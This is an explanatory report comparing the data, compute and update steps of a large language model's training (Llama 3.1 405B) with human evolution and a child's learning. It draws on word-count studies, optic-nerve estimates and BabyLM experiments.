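# Comparing AI training compute and data with evolutionary history and a human lifetime

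## The two analogies and the quantities being compared

Training turns a neural network with random settings into a finished AI model. There is no settled theory of what goals training will produce in systems much more capable than today's, so people who worry about this question often reason from processes that have already produced intelligent creatures. The two main comparisons are with the evolution of the human brain, which took hundreds of millions of years, and with what a single person learns between birth and adulthood. Researchers can at least roughly estimate the size of all three processes, so they can compare them numerically.

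### Selection and learning

Natural selection acts on genomes, the DNA sequences that organisms inherit from their parents. *The Selfish Machine* lists three conditions for it, defined by the biologist Richard Lewontin: traits vary, they are heritable, and survival and reproduction differ with them. Where all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common in the next generation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many ancestral squirrels starved in winter before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight inherited urge to hide nuts survived a little more often and passed the urge on, until it became a compulsion that a squirrel can have without knowing that winter is coming.

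Selection changes the proportions of gene variants in a population, while learning happens within one animal. Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, and the strength of a synapse determines how much one neuron's activity affects the next. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and it also adds and removes them. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of memory and skill. Learning starts in a brain whose general layout depends heavily on genes. The changes it makes are lost when the animal dies, and its offspring inherit its genes but not these changes.

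Learning within a lifetime runs inside the slower process of evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes the sequence for an ordinary animal species. Each generation learns throughout its life, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Only the slight shift in the species' traits caused by differences in reproductive success carries over. Humans are a partial exception, because culture passes some of what one generation learned to the next. The slow search that selects learners is the outer loop of such an arrangement, and the fast learning inside each learner is the inner loop.

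### How a language model is trained

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, called a token. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, which start out random. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token in a sample of English text.

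The first and usually the largest phase is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text that people (for the most part) have already written. Suppose the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next. Its error at that point, the loss, is −log *p*. This is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight at once, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed a little. The basic rule for changing the weights is gradient descent:

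new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The learning rate is small; for the largest Llama 3 model, it peaked at 8 × 10⁻⁵. In practice, the programs that apply the rule, called optimizers, also use earlier slopes to adjust the size of each change, but they still move the weights towards lower loss.

The training software changes the weights once per batch, a large set of tokens, rather than after every token. It averages the loss over the batch and then changes all the weights together, which is called an optimizer step. For most of its pretraining, the largest Llama 3 model used batches of 16 million tokens, or about 12 million words, the length of more than a hundred novels. The model processes every document in a batch with the same weights, so what it might learn from one document can't affect how it processes the others in that batch.

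Pretraining leaves a model that can continue a text but does not behave like an assistant. Developers call everything that comes afterwards "post-training". Some of it is further imitation, this time of good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, a person or a program gives them scores, called rewards, and the optimizer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This training may not include any written correct answers. For Llama 3's post-training, Meta's team chose simpler methods, chiefly imitation of selected answers and training on pairs of answers that annotators had ranked, because they found the more complex reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale. Many later models rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the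 model.

### Why the choice of analogy matters

The two analogies lead to different expectations about what a trained system will end up pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led ancestral humans to leave descendants, but people came to want things that once went along with reproductive success, rather than descendants above all else. Sweet food, for example, signalled nutrition when sugar was scarce and is now a health problem. If AI training works the same way, a system can perform well on its training objective and still acquire goals unlike it, and the difference will show when the system is capable enough to find new ways of satisfying those goals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore recommends that humanity immediately back off from building superintelligence. Quintin Pope argues from a human lifetime. AXRP (2023), an interview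 podcast on AI risk, introduced him as a leading researcher behind shard theory, an approach to alignment that focuses on what AI training and human learning have in common. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope observes that people's values have much in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably does not want a future without dogs, and Pope thinks it unlikely that great power would change this. If AI training resembles this kind of learning, models largely absorb what their developers teach them, and careful choice of training material and rewards should do much to determine what they pursue.

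Pope's version is less reassuring than it may sound, because it does not imply that humans reliably maximize their own reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that would stimulate their reward circuitry to the maximum but kill a family member, because they have come to value the family member and not the reward. In the post, Pope put about 60% of the evidential weight on human learning, 4% on evolution and 36% on everything else, then moved a good deal of that weight towards results from machine learning in a later note.

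*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes another analogy, comparing training to animal breeding, in which a person selects for a purpose. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares pretraining to evolution, because it slowly compresses a huge body of experience into a lasting store, and use of the finished model to a lifetime of learning. On this mapping, people who compare training to a lifetime are applying the analogy to the wrong phase.

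### A reference run

The reference training run in this report is that of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, because it is one of the few large runs for which all the necessary figures are public. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. About half of the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

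The number of optimizer steps takes a little more care. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a schedule in which the learning rate declines over 1,200,000 steps, which is a plan for the run and not a count of what happened. The batch sizes allow a check. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them after 252 million tokens, and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion:

- 252 million ÷ 4 million ≈ 63 steps
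- (2.87 trillion − 252 million) ÷ 8 million ≈ 359,000 steps
- (15.6 trillion − 2.87 trillion) ÷ 16 million ≈ 796,000 steps

The total is about 1.15 million, close enough to the schedule that "about 1.2 million" is a fair round figure.

The run is convenient because its network is dense and its ratio of parameters to training tokens is ordinary for its date. In a dense network, essentially all the weights help process every token, whereas many other large models use only a fraction of theirs at a time. Meta estimated from small-scale experiments that the best use of the same computing budget was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly what it built.

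The run is no longer among the largest. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some thirteen times as much. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and the group extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

These are outsiders' estimates, because the leading laboratories now publish few figures of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they make public, found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year and that companies were among their most opaque on training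 data and training compute. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, the successor to the reference model. Outside estimates can be imprecise. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range, based on the company's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. An older run with published numbers is therefore a better basis for comparison than a newer one with guesses, although the largest runs now use at least ten times as many operations.

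### Distance on a logarithmic scale

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. When quantities differ by many such factors, it is easier to compare their logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give it: 3 for a thousand, 6 for a million. The distance between two numbers *a* and *b* on a logarithmic scale is the difference between their logarithms, which equals the logarithm of their ratio:

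distance = |log₁₀ *a* − log₁₀ *b*| = |log₁₀(*a*/*b*)|

Grok 4, at thirteen times the operations of the reference run, is therefore about 1.1 orders of magnitude away from it. The reference run's own figures look like this:

| Reference run | Figure | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.05 × 10¹¹ | 11.6 |
| Training tokens | 1.56 × 10¹³ | 13.2 |
| Operations (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.6 |
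| Optimizer steps | about 1.2 × 10⁶ | 6.1 |

Whether a number is nearer to one end of a range or the other can depend on whether distance is measured by subtraction or by ratio. For example, 100 is much nearer to 1 than to 1,000 by subtraction (99 away rather than 900), but nearer to 1,000 by ratio (a factor of 10 rather than 100). When the ends are as far apart as a childhood and the history of animal life, subtraction is useless, because almost any number less than half the larger one counts as nearer to the smaller. The claim that training lies somewhere between evolution and lifetime learning therefore only makes sense as a claim about ratios.

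Errors on this scale are also multiplicative. An estimate that could be ten times too high or too low spans two orders of magnitude, so a gap of one order of magnitude between two such estimates means very little. A thousandfold difference in data and a thousandfold difference in steps are both three orders of magnitude, but they may not affect what a learner becomes equally.

### Four quantities

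The first quantity is data, which is what the learner takes in. For a language model, this is tokens. For a child, it could be the words the child hears and reads, or everything the child senses, which is far more. It is not obvious what to count for evolution, since a genome receives no input beyond the survival and reproduction of the organisms that carry it. A learner's sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill. This depends on the learner's prior, which is whatever it assumes or has built in before it sees any data.

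Operations measure the work done on the data. They are easy to define for a computer, but brains do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so any figure for a brain is an estimate of the arithmetic that would do an equivalent job. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for AI forecasting used two such estimates. The lifetime anchor covers the brain of one human growing up, and the evolution anchor covers all animal brains since the first neurons.

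Update steps count how many times the learner changes, and in training each optimizer step is one update. The nearest equivalents are changes to synapses in a brain and generations in evolution. An optimizer step alters every weight in a network, whereas a synaptic change can affect just one synapse and a generation alters the mix of genes across a population.

Information retained is the number of bits stored at the end of the process, whether in a trained model's weights, an adult brain's synapses, or the genome a species passes on. It can be much smaller than the amount of data taken in, and two processes that take in similar amounts of data may retain very different amounts of information.

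## Data: words, tokens and sensory input

Words are the easiest data to compare between a child and a language model, but counting everything the child senses changes the comparison greatly.

### How many words a child hears

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12 and fewer than 100 million by 13. (BabyLM is a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text.) The estimate is based on recordings of 329 families in the Denver area with children between two months and four years old. Each child wore a small pocket recorder for a whole day about once a month. Software separated nearby adult speech from the child's own voice, television and background noise, and estimated how many words the adults spoke. On 70 hours of audio that people also transcribed,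 the software's counts were on average 2% lower than the transcribers'.

The average was about 12,300 adult words in a twelve-hour day, or roughly 4.5 million a year. It hardly changed with age after the first few months, but it varied widely between families, with a standard deviation of about half the average. The software counted any adult speech within about three metres, whether or not the adult was talking to the child. It didn't count television or other children. A four-year-old does not yet read, so reading adds no words to the total.

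Betty Hart and Todd Risley had done this by hand for a 1995 study. According to *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior*, their researchers visited 42 families once a month for 28 months, starting when the child was nine months old, and recorded an hour each time. Extrapolating from these hours to whole days, they projected that by age four, children in poor families would have heard 30 million fewer words than better-off children. The projection was probably too high, because the visits tended to fall in the early evening, when families talk more than usual. In the Denver recordings, the gap between children of the most and least educated mothers was about 4 million words by the same age. Other studies of family homes have found averages of 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour, and the Denver average of about 1,000 is near the bottom of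 that range.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts the approximate upper bound on words heard by age three at 30 to 40 million, which would require hearing about a million words a month. For an average child, Frank uses 1,537 words an hour, taken from manual transcripts of speech in the homes of 42 children. At twelve hours a day, that is 561,000 words a month, or about 20 million by the third birthday.

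There are no comparable recordings behind the figures for older children and teenagers, who also read. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour and arrives at about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The arithmetic works if the person is awake for 16 hours a day:

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million words

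Strictly, 210 million words would be about 280 million tokens, but the difference is too small to matter here. The rate itself is somewhat high. If adult speech continued at the Denver rate until age 18, it would total 81 million words, and at Frank's rate 121 million. Reading for an hour a day from age 8 to 18, at 250 words a minute, would add about 55 million, bringing the total to between 136 and 176 million words. Patel's 200 million is therefore a reasonable round number for a child who reads a lot.

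### Training corpora and the million-fold claim

A corpus is the text that developers train a model on. The leading laboratories mostly keep the size of their corpora secret, so the best figures are for open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. The table compares the corpora of four such models with Patel's 200 million tokens. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout come from a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay argues that unfair comparisons account for most of the apparent gap in sample efficiency between people and AI.

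| Model | Training tokens | Ratio to 200 million | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (reference run) | 15.6 trillion | 78,000 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 | 5.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 | 5.3 |

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", on the basis that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is between 50,000 and 500,000 for corpora of 10 to 100 trillion tokens, and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. Some unpublished corpora may be that large, but for the published ones "about five orders of magnitude" is more accurate.

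Older estimates of the gap are smaller, partly because corpora have grown. Warstadt and colleagues put it at three or four orders of magnitude, with Llama 2 as one of their examples. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) puts it at five to six. The reference run's 15.6 trillion tokens are about 11.7 trillion words, and a 13-year-old has heard at most 100 million. The ratio is 117,000, or just over five orders of magnitude, which is at the bottom of the 2024 range.

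No plausible adjustment to the word counts closes a gap this large. Warstadt and colleagues note that how much adults speak to children can vary by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social classes, but that accounts for only one of the five orders of magnitude. About half of the reference corpus is mathematics, code or text in other languages, and excluding it lowers the ratio from 78,000 to 39,000.

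These counts also exclude the text that models generate during reinforcement learning. Patel points out that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times. It is debatable whether these attempts are data, since the score is the only new information about the world that the model receives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain learns, discusses a similar case in a reply to the LessWrong essay. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, trained on 40 million games. Even if it had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. He adds that people who replay a memory or imagine a chess game are mostly not attending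 to their senses, so their replay takes the place of new sensory input rather than adding to it. If he is right, self-generated text should be counted, and the gap is wider than it appears in the table.

### The optic nerve

Words are a tiny part of what reaches a child's brain. LeCun (2024) estimated the visual part in a lecture at Harvard, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist:

- The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. At 10 bytes per second each, they carry 20 million bytes per second.
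- A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or 57.6 million seconds.
- Multiplying these gives about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.
- A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens, at 2 bytes per token, has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

A four-year-old has therefore seen about 50 times more data than the model, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the model's training text. LeCun concluded that current AI lacks systems that learn how the world works from sensory input.

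The weak point in LeCun's estimate is the figure of 10 bytes per second for each optic nerve fibre. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured how much information guinea pig ganglion cells, the neurons whose long fibres form the optic nerve, carry in their electrical pulses. They measured it in bits. (One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and a byte is eight bits.) According to Live Science, the roughly 100,000 ganglion cells in a guinea pig's retina send about 875,000 bits per second, or just under 9 bits per cell. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, so the researchers estimated its output at around 10 million bits per second. That is about 10 bits per second for each fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure.

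The LessWrong essay uses this rate to redo the calculation for a 12-year-old. It counts the second eye as adding only 20% to the first, because the two eyes see largely the same scene. One million fibres at 10 bits per second each, times 1.2, gives 12 million bits per second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over about 200 million waking seconds.

For a fair comparison, text also has to be measured by its information rather than its storage size. Most characters in English are easy to guess from the preceding text, and the essay assumes that each adds only about one bit. A token of four characters then carries 4 bits, although computers typically use 16 to store it, so a corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as many bits, and about 38 times as many as the reference run's smaller corpus contains. Using the storage size of the 40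 trillion tokens instead would reduce the first ratio to about 4.

LeCun has since lowered his estimate of a child's visual input. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him putting the optic nerve at "about one megabyte per second, give or take", which gives roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in four years. He told a Paris conference in 2026 that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The child no longer has the fifty-fold advantage he once estimated, but he still draws the same conclusion.

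Even the factor of 15 is probably too high as a measure of what a child could learn from. Koch and colleagues measured information over short periods, but a child looks at the same bedroom for years, and the thousandth view contains very little new information. The extrapolation from guinea pigs to people also assumes that the cells signal more or less independently.

A more basic difficulty is that the answer depends on where in the nervous system one counts. The retina has already compressed the image before anything enters the optic nerve. One reply to the LessWrong essay starts further out, from an estimate that the sense organs gather about 10⁹ bits per second. At the other end, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) looks at how fast people think and act. A good player of Twenty Questions can pick out one of about a million things with twenty yes-or-no answers, and the thinking behind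 this takes a few seconds, so the rate is 10 bits per second or less. Over the same 200 million waking seconds, the three rates give totals that are eight orders of magnitude apart:

| Where one counts | Bits per second | Bits by age 12 | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense organs | 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 1,250 times as much |
| Optic nerves | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | about 15 times as much |
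| Thought and behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ | about 80,000 times less |

The figure in the last row is close to the gap in words. None of the three is the correct place to count, because nobody knows how much of the sensory input changes what a child's brain learns.

### Sensory input in tokens

Patel estimates that including sensory input brings a person's total to "10s to 100s of billions of tokens" by adulthood. That is hundreds of times more than words alone, but well short of the corpora in the table. According to the LessWrong essay, a 12-year-old's non-verbal input plausibly matches or exceeds a frontier corpus when counted in the tokens that a multimodal model (one that handles images, sound or video as well as text) would use. The two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

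The estimates differ in how they convert sensory input into tokens. Patel doesn't show the working, but 100 billion tokens over 100,000 waking hours is about 280 tokens per second. A model would receive about that much from one still image per second, encoded as a few hundred tokens. At the 4 bits that a text token carries, the optic nerve's 12 million bits per second would be 3 million tokens per second, or about 10,000 times Patel's rate. A forum post called *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* gets a still larger total of 31,728 trillion tokens by adding up the raw capacity of all the senses over 30 years and dividing by 5 bytes per token. The post calls this a high upper bound and expects that most of the data would compress away.

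Tokens are a natural unit for text because a given tokenizer always splits the same passage in the same way, and the pieces are close to words. For vision, the number of tokens mostly reflects how much detail a model's designers chose to keep. Patel's figure is a fair estimate of what today's software would retain from a childhood on video, and the optic-nerve figure is closer to the input available to the brain, but neither measures a child's training data.

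Models are also trained on visual data, and Byrnes objects to any comparison that counts visual input for the child but only text for the model. He guesses that the visual part of frontier training data would add a lot of bytes. Meta trained Llama 4 on images and video as well as text, so some of the 40 trillion tokens attributed to Llama 4 Scout are not words. LeCun estimates that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour, so about three hours of uploads would match the waking hours of a whole childhood. Patel says that robotics developers have already collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and each million hours equals the waking hours of about ten childhoods. Unlike a model trained on recorded video, children decide where to look and what to pick up, so they can seek out what they don't yet know and find out at once when they were wrong.

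### People who cannot see or hear

People who have never been able to see are not at a severe disadvantage, which is evidence against the idea that the optic nerve supplies the data that makes people intelligent. Mueller and colleagues note that blind children learn language "largely without issue", although they also cite work that links vision to faster language learning. Patel and Byrnes both argue from blind and deafblind people that general intelligence doesn't depend on large amounts of sensory data. Byrnes would put blind and deafblind people on the same charts as sighted children and language models.

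Estimates of how much less data a blind child receives vary widely. Byrnes believes that over 99% of the sensory data going to the brain is visual, but says he hasn't checked the figure and that the way to calculate it is controversial. If the other senses supply 1% of the corrected total, a blind 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, less than half of what the reference corpus contains. The LessWrong essay's guess is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together supply as much data as vision. A blind child would then still have received about 15 times as much data as a 40-trillion-token corpus contains. Whether blind people learn from less data than a language model therefore depends on how much data the other senses supply, which both sources have only guessed.

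The objection to LeCun's comparison holds without that number. People who lack sight, the sense that carries the most bits, still have their general intelligence intact, so a large visual total can't explain the difference between children and models. LeCun's example of physical understanding is that anyone who drops a bottle knows it will fall. A blind child also knows this, from handling things and hearing them land. Several senses carry much of the same information about objects and space, and a learner can apparently do without sight.

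The example of blind children does not show that a child could do without sensory experience, because they still touch things, move about and hear people talk about what is happening around them. A model trained only on text does none of this. Deafblind people may be a stronger test, but Helen Keller, the most famous of them, is a poor example because she could see and hear until she fell ill at 19 months. On LeCun's estimate of waking hours and the corrected rate for the optic nerves, she had by then received about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ bits through her eyes, more than the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. People who are deafblind from birth are a better test, but there are few of them, and many have other medical conditions that affect their development.

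Patel makes a similar argument about language, saying that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens and are still fully intelligent. This is less convincing, because a child in a signing household sees language all day, which a recorder that counts spoken words would miss. Patel would need a count of signs to support his argument, and he does not give one.

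If these cases do show that people need less input than the sensory totals suggest, the gap with language models is larger. A child would then reach adult intelligence on an amount of data closer to the word count, which is five orders of magnitude smaller than a training corpus. The explanation would have to be how the brain learns or what it starts with.

### What would count as evolution's data

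A common reply is that evolution was the human equivalent of pretraining, so a fair comparison should include its data. One could count everything that every ancestor of modern humans sensed. The total would exceed any corpus by many orders of magnitude, but almost none of it affected a genome, because offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

The LessWrong essay suggests a better unit, the organism's lifetime. It treats each lifetime as one rollout, the term in reinforcement learning for a complete attempt at a task that ends in a score, which here is reproductive success. The number of data points would then be the number of lives, including those that left no offspring, because selection works on the difference between them and the rest. A hypothetical species with a million births in each generation would supply 10¹² lives over a million generations. Other numbers would give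 a very different total, so little can be concluded from how close this one is to the 1.56 × 10¹³ tokens of the reference run. The total also depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first neurons or the first cells, and whether it includes only the species on the human line or also their competitors.

A life also isn't equivalent to a token. Each token's loss gives a separate correction for every weight, whereas a life gives selection only one number, the count of surviving offspring. That number depends heavily on luck and doesn't indicate which of the organism's many genes helped. Converting lives into tokens would require knowing how much information selection extracts from each life, but that would measure what the genome retains rather than what evolution took in. For these reasons, nobody has a token count for evolution. A training run uses about five orders of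 magnitude more language than a childhood, but data can't show whether it is closer to a childhood or to evolution.

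## What the data gap says about inherited priors

Children might need less language than models because evolution prepared them for it, because what they hear is easier to learn from, because their brains are larger, or because they learn by a better method. More than one of these explanations could be true. Researchers can't remove evolution's contribution from a child, but they can train a model on only as many words as a child hears and see what it fails to learn. They can also train the same model on different text.

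These experiments also correct a flaw in the raw ratio. The reference run used about 78,000 times as many tokens as a childhood, but it produced a model that can write code in many languages and answer questions about case law, which no 18-year-old has learned to do. Some of the extra data went toward that extra knowledge. Giving the model the same amount of data as a child allows a direct comparison of how much each learns from it.

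### Models on a child's word budget

The BabyLM challenge has run every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. Warstadt and colleagues report that the first round drew 162 models from 31 teams. Slightly more than half of the text the organizers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, mostly film subtitles, and only about 5% was speech addressed to children.

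The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. Individual people score a little under 0.9. The scores below come from Warstadt and colleagues and from a later review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*.

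| Model | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 0.75 |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 10 million words | 0.80 |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 100 million words | 0.85 |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 10 million words | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 100 million words | 0.86 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 |

Llama 2 had about 15,000 times as much text as ELC-BERT and did no better, so for everyday grammar, a suitable design makes up for nearly all of the missing data. The same was true on another test, which checks whether a model relies on grammatical patterns or superficial ones. Researchers train the model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule, such as "the sentence contains an adjective", and a superficial one, such as "the sentence contains the word *the*", and then see which rule it applies to new sentences. On a scale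 from −1 (always superficial) to 1 (always grammatical), ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Most other entries leaned towards the superficial rule.

The winning models learned somewhat differently from a child. Both are variants of BERT, which learns by filling in blanked-out words and can use the words on either side, whereas a child hears words in order. GPT-BERT is also trained to predict the next word. Both models were also trained on the same text many times, which the first two rounds did not limit. The third round capped the 100-million-word track at a billion words including repeats, or ten passes. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child.

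The results of that round suggest that progress has slowed. The organizers retrained GPT-BERT under the new cap as a baseline, and its best version averaged 63.0 across the language tasks. The best new entry in the 100-million-word track reached 58.4, but in the 10-million-word track, a new entry beat the old winner 58.3 to 57.3.

Language models trained on a child's amount of text do worse on harder grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first "is", would give "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children seldom hear sentences that would rule out the simpler rule, and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued from cases like this that some constraints on grammar must be innate. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models barely beat chance at forming questions, and that going from 10 million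 to 50 million words did not help. On a wider set of such constructions, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 0.65. They conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, because no model has yet learned this grammar from as little text as a child gets. The failures don't prove him right, since a different model without built-in grammar might succeed.

Models trained on child-sized datasets fall further behind outside grammar. Charpentier and colleagues found that theirs couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, and they cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for doing so appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. On a test of everyday knowledge about objects, space and people, where guessing scores 0.5, their models scored about 0.55. A 12-year-old understands such things easily, but didn't learn them mostly from words.

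### Whether children get better data

Parents speak to small children in short, simple sentences about things in front of them, which might be unusually good training data. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested this by training a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, separately on five datasets of about 29 million words each. One was CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, most of them aged two to five. Another was family conversations written by GPT-4. They tested grammar with a simpler relative of BLiMP, and word meaning by measuring how well the model's word-similarity scores correlated with people's.

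| Training text | Grammar (% correct) | Word similarity (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3 | 0.24 |
| Invented conversations | 78.5 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0 | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9 | 0.42 |

Real speech with children was no better than an encyclopedia for teaching models grammar, and it was the worst of the five datasets for meaning. The order of the material hardly mattered. Models trained on the conversations from the youngest child to the oldest scored 75.6% on grammar, against 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. BabyLM entrants have often tried putting easy text first in many other ways, mostly without success. Feng and colleagues infer that the explanation is children's more efficient way of learning rather than better data.

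*Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found more mixed results. Child-directed speech improved grammatical judgments in models trained on French or English alone, while Wikipedia was consistently better for meaning. Neither study found an advantage nearly large enough to explain a data gap of several orders of magnitude.

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) came closer to the experience of particular children by using transcripts of videos from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. The largest family supplied about 725,000 tokens. All 20 supplied 2.8 million, which is at most about five months of speech at the rate Frank uses for an average child. GPT-2 models trained on single families averaged 55% on grammar, and one trained on all 20 reached 67%. Scores for world knowledge stayed at chance (50%) regardless of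 how much of the data a model was trained on. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families scored several points apart, so quality matters to some extent. More varied and more predictably structured speech tended to give better models.

A transcript omits the pointing, the tone of voice and the object under discussion. BabyLM has tried to add some of this back. Hu, Mueller and colleagues found in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that no model trained on images and text in 2024 beat the organizers' baselines. The only image entry in 2025 also fell short of the baselines. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image features they supplied were partly to blame. They also let models practise writing with a larger model that corrected or scored the results, but this worked less well than ordinary training on text. The organizers have merged both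 tracks into the main ones for the fourth round, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling a cup while someone talks about it, so these failures are weak evidence about what such experience does for a child.

Experiments of this kind are also limited in what they can reveal about children, because they show which text is good for GPT-2. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to something in speech that a language model cannot detect, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver. If so, the data would be better for a child only because the child was born prepared to use it.

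### Word learning that speeds up

The clearest difference in how children and models learn comes from vocabulary. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank measured this change in 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, whose parents had repeatedly ticked off the words they said on a checklist. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of age:

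odds of saying the word = constant × age^κ

If every hour of speech counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words from CHILDES, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly they learned to predict each word. The exponent clustered around 1. It stayed near 1 when Frank trained separate models on increasing amounts of text, starting at half a million words, to simulate a child getting older. The models improved steadily with new data but didn't get better at learning from it.

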